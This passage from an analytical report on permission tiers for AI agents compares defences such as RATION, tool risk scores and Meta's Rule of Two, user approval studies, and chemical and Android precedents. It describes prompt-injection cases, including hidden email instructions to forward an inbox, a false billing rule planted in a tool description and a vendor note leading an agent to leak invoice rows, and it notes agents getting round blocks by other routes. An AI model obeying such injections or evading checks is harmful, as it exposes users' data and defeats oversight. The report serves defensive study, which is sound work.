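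These thresholds are therefore not firm limits. If the threshold for calls that change something starts at 10, an agent can make 100 such calls after six interruptions if it repeats its proposal each time. An agent under an attacker's control might do that. Du and colleagues suggest that a product with a user present could ask the user instead.

RATION was tested mainly against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The first figure in each cell is for an agent with no added defence, and the second is for the same agent with RATION.

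| Test set | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

These are good results, especially because the agents still finished most of their normal work. The models were GPT-5.4 for DTap and GPT-4.1 for the rest, chosen partly because enough attacks succeed against them to test a defence.

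The running totals account for only part of the reduction in successful attacks. Du and colleagues switched on the controls one after another, for the telecom tasks in DTap and for all of AgentDyn, and measured how many attacks still succeeded.

| Controls in use | DTap (telecom) | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| User's limits on single calls | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Also the user's limits on totals | 14.7% | 9.1% |
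| Also the list of allowed tools | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Also the thresholds from past runs | 6.4% | 1.4% |

The two kinds of total account for 17.8 of the 52.3 percentage points by which attacks fell on AgentDyn, but only 2.5 of 35.9 on the telecom tasks. Adding the controls in a different order might have changed these shares, since two controls can stop the same attack. In both cases, checks on single calls reduced attacks the most. If a user names one recipient, for example, software can block an email to anyone else without keeping a total. When Du and colleagues added the thresholds from past runs, the share of AgentDyn tasks completed under attack fell from 63.6% to 57.3%.

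Attackers who knew how RATION worked did better. The strongest such attack succeeded in 15.7% of the telecom cases. In one case, the attacker added a false billing rule to a tool's description, and the agent told a customer that a bill of $75.89 came to $80. The agent had made the correct tool call with the correct customer number, so the software had nothing to block. When Du and colleagues restored the original descriptions before each run, the success rate fell to 1.2%.

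These tests measure how often an attacker reaches a goal. They don't isolate slow losses like the 200 refunds, and RATION as described could miss those because its totals cover only one task, from the user's request to the end of the work. If an agent handled each customer's refund as a separate task, the total would restart from zero each time. To catch such losses, a company needs a total for the account or the day, shared by all its agents. Someone who knows the daily limit can still stay just below it every day.

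Du and colleagues also acknowledge that their system doesn't cover limits that aren't simple sums (as with the last copy of the database) or relationships between different tools (as with the invoice on the help page). RATION would stop the invoice from appearing there only if another rule applied, for instance if posting to the page wasn't on the list of allowed tools.

### A cap on points for tools

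Another approach is to score the agent's whole set of tools before it starts work. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose such a score for banks:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

- R is the agent's risk score, up to a maximum of 38.
- I is the worst harm the agent could cause, from 1 to 10.
- A is its autonomy, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions).
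- T is the tool score. Each tool adds between 0.5 points, if it only reads internal data, and 5 points, if it makes irreversible changes. The total stops at 20.

Agents that score 28.5 or more go in Tier 1, the strictest, those that score at least 15.2 but less than 28.5 go in Tier 2, and the rest go in Tier 3. Because T is capped at 20, tools can contribute at most 8.0 points. Narayanan and Nagaraj conclude that the number of tools alone can never move an agent out of Tier 3.

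The cap keeps a large number of read-only tools from inflating an agent's score. One of Narayanan and Nagaraj's 17 example agents searches a bank's logs and documents with 60 such tools. If the score simply added up the tools, without a cap or weights for the two parts, this agent would get 32 points, which they say would wrongly rank it near the top tier. With the cap it gets 9.2. The lower score is more sensible because 60 ways of looking things up are not as dangerous as one way of moving money.

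However, the conclusion holds only for agents with low scores for harm and autonomy. Once I × A reaches 12, a full tool score is enough to move an agent into Tier 2. An agent that scores 5 for both gets 15.0 points before counting any tools, and a single read-only tool brings it to 15.2. Seven of the 17 example agents would be one tier lower without their points for tools.

More seriously, the cap can hide a dangerous addition. Suppose the bank gives its document-searching agent another tool, which posts to a public website. The agent can now publish anything it finds, but its tool score is already at the maximum, so it stays at 9.2 and in Tier 3. Without the cap, and counting a public post as irreversible, its score would have risen from 13.2 to 15.2 and put it in Tier 2. Even then, it would have moved up because of the number of tools. The same new tool would have added the same points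 to an agent with nothing private to read.

A careful assessor would raise the agent's harm score after such a change, which could also move it to a stricter tier. But this depends on the assessor noticing the combination, because the formula only records their judgment. The cap also understates the risk of irreversible tools. Four of them reach the 20-point cap, so a fifth adds nothing to the score, whatever it does. A designer could keep the cap for read-only tools and remove it for the rest.

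Narayanan and Nagaraj also track which agents depend on one another. If an agent fails its tests, their system blocks every agent that uses its output, directly or through other agents. In a simulation, one failure blocked six of the other 16 agents. This contains a known failure, but it doesn't prevent harm from combining agents that each pass their tests. For example, one agent could read private files and send summaries to another that posts them in public.

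### Rules against combinations

An agent with 50 tools has 1,225 possible pairs of tools and 19,600 possible groups of three. Labeling each tool with a few properties and restricting how those properties combine is much less work than checking every pair or group.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) does this with three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
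- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must supervise the agent. Meta based the rule partly on Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), which warned about combining private data, untrusted content and external communication.

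Meta's main example is an assistant that reads and answers a user's email. An attacker could send a message with hidden instructions to forward the contents of the inbox. The developer can prevent this by removing any one of the properties. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, work in a test environment without real data, or send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The rule doesn't depend on recognising the hidden instructions, which is a major advantage because filters for them have a poor record. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes a study in which persistent attackers got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

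Willison liked the rule but objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent that reads hostile web pages and can change things may do damage even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without B can change only unimportant things. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but the rule now depends heavily on what counts as "sensitive". Two engineers could disagree about whether a shared calendar is sensitive, and if it isn't classed that way, a hostile web page could lead the agent to cancel everyone's meetings.

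The rule also allows the combination that puts the invoice on the help page. Reading invoices is property B and posting is property C, so an agent that takes instructions only from trusted staff has just two of the three properties. Meta designed the rule to stop prompt injection and states that it does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. The agent at Anthropic mentioned earlier made such a mistake when it tried to publish an internal report, with no attacker involved.

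To prevent this kind of leak, a host has to keep a record of what the agent has already done. In a version Meta mentions, an agent browses the internet first, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Similarly, a host could require approval for the accounting agent's public posts once it has looked up an invoice. The look-up and the post would each keep a mild tier, and only the sequence would require approval. The drawback is that the agent would also need approval to post the opening hours if it had looked up an invoice that morning.

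The host also needs a record of which tools have which properties. MCP's annotations help with two of these properties by indicating whether a tool changes its environment and whether it deals with outside parties. No annotation indicates that a tool returns private data, so the company would have to add that label itself, as Noyan's fictional company did when it kept database access and outside email apart.

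Strict separation can make an agent much less useful. Du and colleagues compared RATION with other defences, including CaMeL, which keeps untrusted content away from the part of the system that can act. On AgentDojo, CaMeL let only 0.2% of attacks succeed, but the agent completed 42.5% of its normal tasks, compared with 86.0% without a defence. On AgentDyn, where agents have to change their plans as they discover new information, the agent completed none of its normal tasks. CaMeL is stricter than Meta's rule requires, and these figures come from the developers of a competing system, but the problem is real because agents often read outside content to decide what to do next.

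Many of the most useful agents need all three properties. An email assistant that can't read messages from strangers will miss new customers, and one that can't reply saves its user little time. Meta's usual answer is to have a person approve the risky step, though it warns that users may confirm prompts blindly. It also acknowledges that approval poorly suits agents that work in the background, since no one may be available to answer.

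## What happens when a tier asks a person to approve

The middle tier of most permission schemes for agents relies on a person to notice what is wrong with a request before approving it. If they miss the problem, the approval protects nobody. Typically the user sees the text of a command and clicks to allow or refuse it, often while thinking about something else.

### What a 97% approval rate means

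Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. The rate can't show that by itself, because most prompts are for safe, routine commands. If one prompt in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer and a user who refuses one prompt in 100 at random both approve 99% of prompts, but the random user stops only 1% of the dangerous actions.

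Users are much more critical of plans than of permission prompts, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Many of them may prefer another method, whereas a permission prompt usually concerns one step of a method they have already accepted. The gap therefore doesn't prove that people neglect prompts, but it suggests which questions engage them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they step in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while only 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

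### One dangerous command per tester

A researcher measuring attention has to know which prompts are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

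The testers blocked 143 of these dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same ones. Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked about 17%, and those who had already answered at least 50 prompts blocked about 5%. Each tester saw only one such command, so these two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been answering quickly from the start. Even if fatigue explains the whole drop, showing fewer prompts would not have solved the problem, because the fresher testers still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

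The testers also blocked only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a command that wiped the disk would have destroyed nothing of theirs, so some may have seen no reason to refuse. Developers might take more care with their own code. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was also testing its own product, on commands obvious enough that a classifier should do well. The 13.6% is therefore a weak estimate of how often working developers stop a dangerous command, but the true rate would have to be more than six times as high to match the classifier's. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval, but points out that it still let 11% of the commands through.

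Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real work, using its harm and consent ratings of flagged sessions from May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

This comparison involves people with real work at stake, but they chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions Anthropic's safety system flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, of which 63 were seriously harmful. If the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report the number of flagged sessions or the total for either mode.

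### Reviewers who caught more

People did much better in two smaller experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, for example by reading the user's private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task.

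In a second group, a model allowed eight of the harmless actions and asked participants about the remaining ten actions, including all seven that overreached. These participants blocked 53.9%, so seeing fewer prompts, most of them worth refusing, didn't make them more alert. However, even 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) varied what the approval prompt showed in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. A reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse, because the recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary.

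Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four prompts.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
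| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The last step, which only rearranged that information, may also have helped, but the experiment was too small to be sure. Reviewers who saw either of the two fuller prompts also found the work considerably more demanding.

In these two experiments, participants should have refused between 39% and 70% of requests, depending on their group, so they soon had reason to look for bad ones. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session that could run past 50 prompts. The better results may therefore be due as much to the frequency of bad requests as to the clearer wording. Nobody has tested the most detailed prompt in ordinary work, where bad requests are rare.

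### How users move actions into looser tiers

Users who tire of approval prompts can get rid of them. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Most of the rules appear to be broad. 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

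A company may believe that shell commands are in its "ask" tier when half of its developers have moved them to "run freely". Auto mode ignores the broadest permission rules, but they take effect again when the user leaves auto mode.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and links 105 of them partly to the user's role as reviewer. In 80 of the 105, users had let actions run without prompting, and in 31 (with some overlap), they had approved a prompt that showed the command but not what it would do to their files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything. The reports don't measure how often agents do damage, because most harmless sessions go unreported.

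Developers report more careful review than the tester study found. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Many people therefore apply their own informal tiers to the prompts.

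Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't reliably review its approval prompts with the same care. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved some type of action without close review, which wasn't clearly different from the 67% of other developers who did so. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users may hear about more problems and face more prompts, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

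Users can write rules calmly in advance, before any work is waiting. To test whether this avoids the problem, Yan had a third group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the prompt appeared. They then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on every action one at a time. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in the third group.

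It isn't clear why the rule-writers were more lenient. Some may have felt that their rules already protected them. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, and the group saw prompts only where they had chosen "ask". Still, people clearly find "ask" an easy answer when they don't want to decide.

### The price of asking about everything

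In their study of MCP tools, Yao and colleagues found that if every application asked for approval before running any tool not annotated as safe, the share of pairings of applications and tools in which a destructive tool runs without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But this strict default would also raise the share of pairings with harmless tools that trigger a prompt from 32.5% to 82.6%. Most of the extra prompts would go to users of applications that now never ask.

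A search program had flagged all the harmless tools in that calculation as possibly destructive, so the increase for plain look-up tools could be different.

A prompt appears in the calculation as an approval step whether or not anyone reads it. Suppose agents make 100 dangerous calls, spread evenly over the pairings. The strict default would put about 55 more of them in front of a person. How many that person would stop depends on which experiment is the best guide:

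- At the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers managed, about seven or eight.
- At the 5% of testers who had already answered 50 prompts, about three.
- At the 76% that reviewers managed with the fullest prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, about 42.

A designer who adds prompts without improving them could therefore interrupt people far more often and prevent little harm.

### The exclamation mark on the bottle

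Chemical regulators also rely on people to notice and understand warnings, and their middle tier has the weakest symbol. The skull and crossbones marks the three most severe GHS categories for poisons and is widely understood. The *Review of the Literature on Determinants of Chemical Hazard Information Recall* describes a South African study in which 81% of workers knew what it meant. Only two of the other 11 symbols were familiar to more than half of them.

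Far fewer people understand the exclamation mark, which appears on milder poisons and irritants. Eurobarometer's *Chemical safety* surveyed 27,929 people across the EU in late 2016. Of these, 63% had seen the symbol, but only 17% picked its correct meaning, skin irritant, from a list, while 31% thought it meant an environmental hazard. *Safety culture and perception of warning signs of chemical hazards* found that, among 68 hospital cleaners in Tehran, 25% understood the skin irritant sign and 78% understood the one for acute poisons.

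The symbol is part of the problem because it covers several unrelated hazards. A person who sees it knows to be careful but not whether to put on gloves or open a window. Similarly, a prompt that shows a command with the question "Allow?" signals a risk without identifying it.

More detail doesn't necessarily help. *Consumer understanding of the safety label and pictograms on household detergent products* (Baert, Boeije and colleagues, 2017) tested three versions of a detergent label on 1,800 consumers. Even when invited to study the label, people didn't look at it long enough to read everything. They preferred the simpler versions but remembered the safety instructions poorly with all three. The detergent industry paid for the study and wanted simpler labels, so it had no motive to play down their benefits.

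Most participants relied on what they already knew. A large majority would correctly rinse a splashed eye with water, but almost nobody said they would consult the label after an accident. An experienced programmer may likewise recognise a dangerous command without help from the prompt, but only if they read the command before approving it.

None of these chemical studies tested whether frequent warnings make people ignore each one, though a warehouse worker who sees a skull on every drum might plausibly stop noticing it. Salerno and colleagues cite more direct evidence from computer research, in which repeated security warnings reduced people's attention. The poor results of Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts fit that pattern.

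### What to ask, and how often

A person is most useful when the decision depends on something only that person knows. With the old branches, software could detect that the command would delete shared work but not whether the user wanted that. The prompt could read, "Delete the shared branches too, or only the ones on your computer?" The user could answer in seconds without understanding the command. Most of the classifier's errors that Anthropic examined concerned consent, so such questions would also help where the software is weakest. Developers seem willing to answer them, since 57% of those surveyed by Wu and colleagues wanted an agent to check in when its instructions were ambiguous.

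For actions whose danger comes from earlier steps, the prompt should repeat the limit the user set and state what the action would do overall. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers took 17 seconds longer with this kind of prompt than with a bare description, and they stopped 31 more of every 100 unsafe requests. If a reviewer's time costs a dollar a minute, the extra 17 seconds cost 28 cents, so the longer prompt is worthwhile for any request with an expected loss above about 91 cents. This estimate ignores the few extra legitimate requests that reviewers refused and assumes that people would stay as alert when unsafe requests are rare.

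People can spend half a minute on each decision only if they have few to make. Anthropic says that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from prompts. At 33 seconds each, 200 careful decisions would take an hour and 50 minutes, while ten would take less than six minutes. No study has found a safe number, but ten a day is a more sensible starting point than 200. To reach ten, a designer has to let harmless and easily reversed actions run without approval and leave routine judgements to a classifier.

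Approval should not be the only protection against a disaster. Even with the most detailed prompt, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. If an agent could delete a company's only copy of its customer records, making a backup or blocking the deletion is a better control than asking a person to approve it. Willison would go further and keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm if something went wrong.

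Salerno and colleagues recommend that approval prompts let users refuse either one action or the whole approach, since an agent told only "no" may try to reach the same result another way. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired. A host that offers "don't ask again" after the tenth approval could limit the new rule to that exact command and project, so that a developer tired of approving the same test doesn't end up allowing every Python program.

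A company can test whether its own middle tier works by copying the tester study. It could occasionally show staff fake dangerous requests that do nothing if approved, and record how many they stop. The approval rate can't replace this count, because it would be close to 97% whether staff caught most of the fakes or almost none.

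## How far the record of chemicals and pathogens applies to AI agents

A designer of agent permissions could accept everything that chemists and microbiologists have learned about tiers and still doubt that it applies to software. The argument that it does has four steps:

1. Chemical and biosafety schemes sort very different hazards into a few ordered tiers and tie each tier to a set of controls.
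2. The documented failures of those schemes came from that structure.
3. Permission schemes for agents have the same structure.
4. Agent schemes will therefore probably fail in similar ways.

The description of the older schemes is accurate enough, although the order of the tiers doesn't always mean the same thing. The GHS ranks poisons by dose but carcinogens mainly by the strength of the evidence, so a weak carcinogen with convincing data ranks above a strong one that scientists only suspect. The description of agent schemes fits some better than others. AWS and Younesi use ordered tiers much like the chemical ones. Claude Code's auto mode has a cut-off but no standing tier for most calls, so those calls can't be in an outdated tier.

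### Which failures come from the tiers themselves

The tiered structure caused only some of these failures. Two nearly identical poisons get different labels because a cut-off falls between them, and a scheme without cut-offs would avoid that. But a supplier with bad data would report a wrong value on any scale, however fine. The gas from mixing bleach and ammonia goes unrated because each manufacturer rates only its own product, and more precise ratings wouldn't help. People who click "Allow" without reading would do the same if the prompt showed a score.

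Finer tiers would therefore fix only some of these problems. Agent systems mostly share the causes of the others. Developers label their own tools, hosts usually approve calls one at a time, and users get tired. Researchers have already measured several of these problems in agent systems, so designers don't need the chemical record as evidence of them. The chemical record is more useful for failures that take years to appear, such as obsolete entries that nobody removes, because MCP's annotations date only from 2025.

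### Successes that leave no record

When a worker sees a skull on a drum and puts on gloves, no one files an accident report. A collection of wrong labels therefore leaves out the injuries that correct labels prevented, which makes any scheme look worse than it is.

The European Commission's *Findings of the Fitness Check of the most relevant chemicals legislation* (2019) tried to weigh the costs and benefits of more than 40 laws, including CLP. It concluded that they were fit for purpose overall and gave people and the environment a high level of protection. Industry spent several billion euros a year on complying, while the benefits included lower healthcare costs and fewer early deaths. The report calls CLP a cornerstone of the system because laws on products such as detergents, cosmetics and pesticides reuse its hazard criteria. This lets lawmakers write a rule for a whole category without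 assessing every substance again.

This is weak evidence for the tiers themselves. The 40 laws also include product rules and workplace protections that might have worked with some other classification. The Commission left out REACH, the law on chemical testing, and had trouble separating REACH's effects from those of the laws it did assess. It had also largely proposed the legislation it was judging. The share of hazardous chemicals in total production had hardly changed, and the Commission found a considerable lack of information about how many products complied. The stable share doesn't show whether the laws worked, since a label can make people handle a substance more safely without reducing its sales.

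### Laboratory infections by risk group

Biosafety has more direct evidence, because a laboratory infection is a clear, countable failure. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) reports 309 infections and 16 incidents in which a pathogen escaped containment, found by searching journals, databases and online reports.

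| Risk group of the pathogen | Infections | Escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 251 (81%) | 3 |
| 2 or 3, depending on the country | 12 (4%) | 0 |
| 3 | 39 (13%) | 12 |
| 4 | 3 (1%) | 1 |
| None assigned | 4 (1%) | 0 |

The table gives the pathogen's risk group, not the biosafety level of the laboratory, so it can't show how many people caught an infection in a BSL-2 or BSL-3 room. There were 6.4 times as many infections from group 2 pathogens as from group 3, but that doesn't show that group 2 is the riskiest to work with. A person working with group 2 is more likely to be infected than one working with group 3 only if fewer than 6.4 times as many people work with group 2, and nobody knows the true ratio. Blacksell and colleagues suggest that strict rules keep the number of people working with groups 3 and 4 small, which would lower the count even if the precautions did nothing. They also suggest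 that people may see less risk in group 2 work, in which case a lower tier could itself make staff careless.

Calculating an infection rate requires a count of the people exposed, which is rarely available in this field. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* gives a count for the United States, where 10,639 workers had approval in 2010 to handle a restricted list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories reported 11 infections from that list, none of them fatal or passed on to anyone else. If the workforce stayed about the same size, that is roughly 1.5 infections per 10,000 workers a year. This rate is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the stricter controls kept infections low, because there is no comparable rate for people who work with *Salmonella*.

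The counts are also far from complete. Blacksell and colleagues found 28 infections in all of Europe over more than two decades, but a Belgian survey cited in *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* found 94 in Belgium alone between 2007 and 2012. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) found 712 worldwide from 2000 to 2024. That is more than twice Blacksell and colleagues' worldwide total, although the newer review covered only about three more years.

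Procedural errors caused 69% of the 309 infections. These errors included sniffing a bacterial culture and failing to wash hands properly after taking off gloves. Moving the pathogen to another risk group would not have prevented either mistake. But they also included choosing the wrong protective equipment, which a wrong classification might sometimes cause.

Deaths were few but unevenly spread within group 2. One of the 154 people infected with *Salmonella* Typhimurium died, compared with three of the seven infected with *Neisseria meningitidis*, which causes meningitis and is usually placed in the same group. Severe cases are more likely to be published, so the true gap may be smaller, but this looks like another case of one tier containing unlike hazards.

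Incident counts also don't show how many people each incident harmed. In 2019, a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and the *Brucella* bacteria that escaped infected 10,528 people, 34 times the total number of laboratory infections in the review. Containment has also failed at the highest biosafety level. According to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, the SARS virus escaped from a BSL-4 laboratory in Taiwan in 2003.

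A 1951 survey of about 5,000 American laboratories found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths. Blacksell and colleagues think infections have become less frequent since then, possibly because of better practices, better diagnostic technology and more awareness of the danger. The Asia-Pacific review also credits vaccines. Some of the better practices have little to do with tiers. In an early study of typhoid among laboratory workers, 16 of the 23 infections with a known route came from sucking liquid into a glass tube by mouth, which laboratories now forbid at every biosafety level.

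The evidence is therefore consistent with tiers that prevent a good deal of harm, but it can't show how much. It also weakens the argument from failures, because a scheme can mislabel many items and still be much better than no scheme, and nobody has compared the two directly.

### What agents do that chemicals can't

A chemical is equally toxic whatever its label says, but an agent that can't delete a file with one command may write a script that deletes it. Tiers for individual tools or commands are therefore less effective, because the agent can reach the same result through a tool in a milder tier. Chemical companies do something similar, but over years. The fitness check describes firms replacing a hazardous substance with an alternative that regulators are likely to ban later, and many of those consulted wanted regulators to assess similar substances as a group. The equivalent for agents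 is to protect the thing at risk, for example by having the operating system make a folder read-only, so that the protection applies whichever command the agent tries.

The same flexibility makes excessive caution less harmful. An agent that is blocked unnecessarily can often find a safer route within seconds, whereas a manufacturer whose product carries a needlessly severe label may lose customers for years.

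An action's risk can also change within minutes. Deleting a remote branch may be harmless at 10:00, just after a programmer has merged it, and destructive at 10:05 if a colleague has pushed new work to it. A tier assigned in advance therefore works less well for this action than for a solvent, whose toxicity stays the same in the warehouse. The host has to check the branch immediately before deleting it, and even then a colleague could push new work between the check and the deletion.

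An error rate that is acceptable in a laboratory may be far too high for AI agents, because agents can act far more often. Suppose a scheme wrongly clears one harmful action for every 100,000 actions it reviews. A laboratory that carries out 50 procedures each working day would see such an error about once in eight years, while a company whose agents make a million calls a day would see ten a day. But if somebody recognises these errors, the company can also collect as many examples in one day as the laboratory would in 80 years, and use them to correct the rule.

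Three other differences favour agents. The first is logging, which supplies the exposure figures that biosafety lacks. If a host records every tool call, its developer can divide the harmful calls in each tier by all the calls in that tier and check whether the "high" tier is more dangerous than the "medium" one. This makes tiers much easier to correct. But the log won't show damage that someone discovers a month later, and outsiders can't calculate a rate when a company publishes only part of the data, as Anthropic did with its flagged sessions.

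Software companies can also change a rule for all their users at once. A developer who finds a dangerous command can add it to a block list the same day, whereas the EU has postponed some of its 2024 changes to chemical labels until 2028. Tiers work better when errors are corrected quickly, but fast updates also spread mistakes quickly, and they don't reach permission rules that users have written themselves.

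The most valuable difference may be that when an agent calls a tool, the host can use context to classify that use as well as the tool, which a solvent's supplier can't do. This removes much of the trade-off that divided microbiologists, as long as the host has the information it needs. That information may be incomplete, as with auto mode's classifier, which doesn't receive the results of earlier tool calls.

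Because of these differences, assigning a tier once and leaving it unchanged suits agents less well than chemicals, while having software assign the tier at the time of each call suits agents better.

### Android's "normal" and "dangerous" permissions

Phone apps are a closer precedent for AI agents than chemicals or pathogens are. Outside developers write them, users grant them permissions, and software enforces those permissions. Android blocks an app from sending text messages without permission, while a label on a chemical drum only warns people about what is inside.

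Android's *&lt;permission&gt;*, a reference page for developers, defines two main tiers of permission. A "normal" permission carries minimal risk to the user, and the system grants it automatically at installation. A "dangerous" permission gives access to private data or control over the device that could harm the user, so the system may ask the user for confirmation. Two further levels depend on who signed or supplied the app and don't involve the user.

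In Android's early versions, people saw an app's permissions on the last screen before installation and had to accept them all or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users online and studied 25 in a laboratory to test whether this worked. The laboratory participants installed a shopping app on their own phones without knowing the study was about security. Only 17% looked at the permissions, and 42% didn't know the screen listed any. Three said they used to look but had stopped. About 90% of apps showed such warnings at the time.

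Fewer people understood the permissions than paid attention to them. Only eight of 302 survey respondents (3%) answered three questions about permissions correctly. Android's broad headings for groups of permissions caused some of the confusion. The permission to make phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and while 35% of respondents knew that it let an app place calls, 32% thought it let the app charge their credit card. Laboratory participants did no better than chance when asked whether an app on their phone could send text messages.

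The system still helped some people. One in five laboratory participants knew about the warnings and understood them reasonably well. Felt and colleagues suggested that this minority could protect others by writing reviews, which 71% of survey respondents had read before their last installation. Reviews might also work for MCP servers, which many people install, but not for a command that only one user sees.

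### Fewer questions, asked later

The same year, Felt, Egelman and colleagues (2012), in *How to Ask For Permission*, proposed choosing the control separately for each permission, according to a series of questions:

1. If the user can easily undo the action, or abuse would only be annoying, grant the permission automatically and show which app used it.
2. If the user starts the action or can edit it, build the permission into the task. For example, choosing a photo gives the app access to that photo.
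3. Otherwise, ask when the app needs the permission.
4. Ask at installation only if the app must later act without waiting for the user.

They applied this to 83 permissions and found that 55% could be granted without asking the user and another 23% could be granted as part of the task. Only 16% needed a prompt during use, and 6% needed a warning at installation. In the 20 most popular free iPhone apps, users would have seen an average of one prompt for every four apps. The severity judgements came from a survey of 3,115 smartphone users. Felt, Egelman and Wagner (2012) report in *I've Got 99 Problems, But Vibration Ain't One* that, as far as they knew, phone makers had not based their choice of warnings on user research.

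Starting with Android 6 in 2015, apps asked for a dangerous permission the first time they needed it, and users could refuse it without giving up the app. Earlier research supported the change. It had found that few people read the list of permissions at installation, and that those who did couldn't tell what the app would use each permission for. Android's developers had originally avoided prompts during use because they feared that people would learn to click "OK" without reading, but people did the same at installation.

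Android's "dangerous" permission tier kept its name when its controls changed. Under Android's rules for phone makers, the new prompts apply only to apps built for the newer system, so for a time the "dangerous" label could carry different controls for two apps on the same phone. This is category drift, although the change was deliberate and an improvement.

Asking at every use would have been impossible. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, calculate that asking about just 10% of requests would produce a prompt every three minutes, so asking about all of them would produce one every 18 seconds. They followed 131 people for an average of 32 days and periodically asked whether they would have allowed an app's latest access to their data. They then worked out how often different policies would have matched the answers:

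| Policy | Match with users' wishes |
|---|---|
| Ask at installation | 25% |
| Ask at first use and remember the answer | 84% |
| Let a classifier decide, and ask when it is unsure | About 95% |

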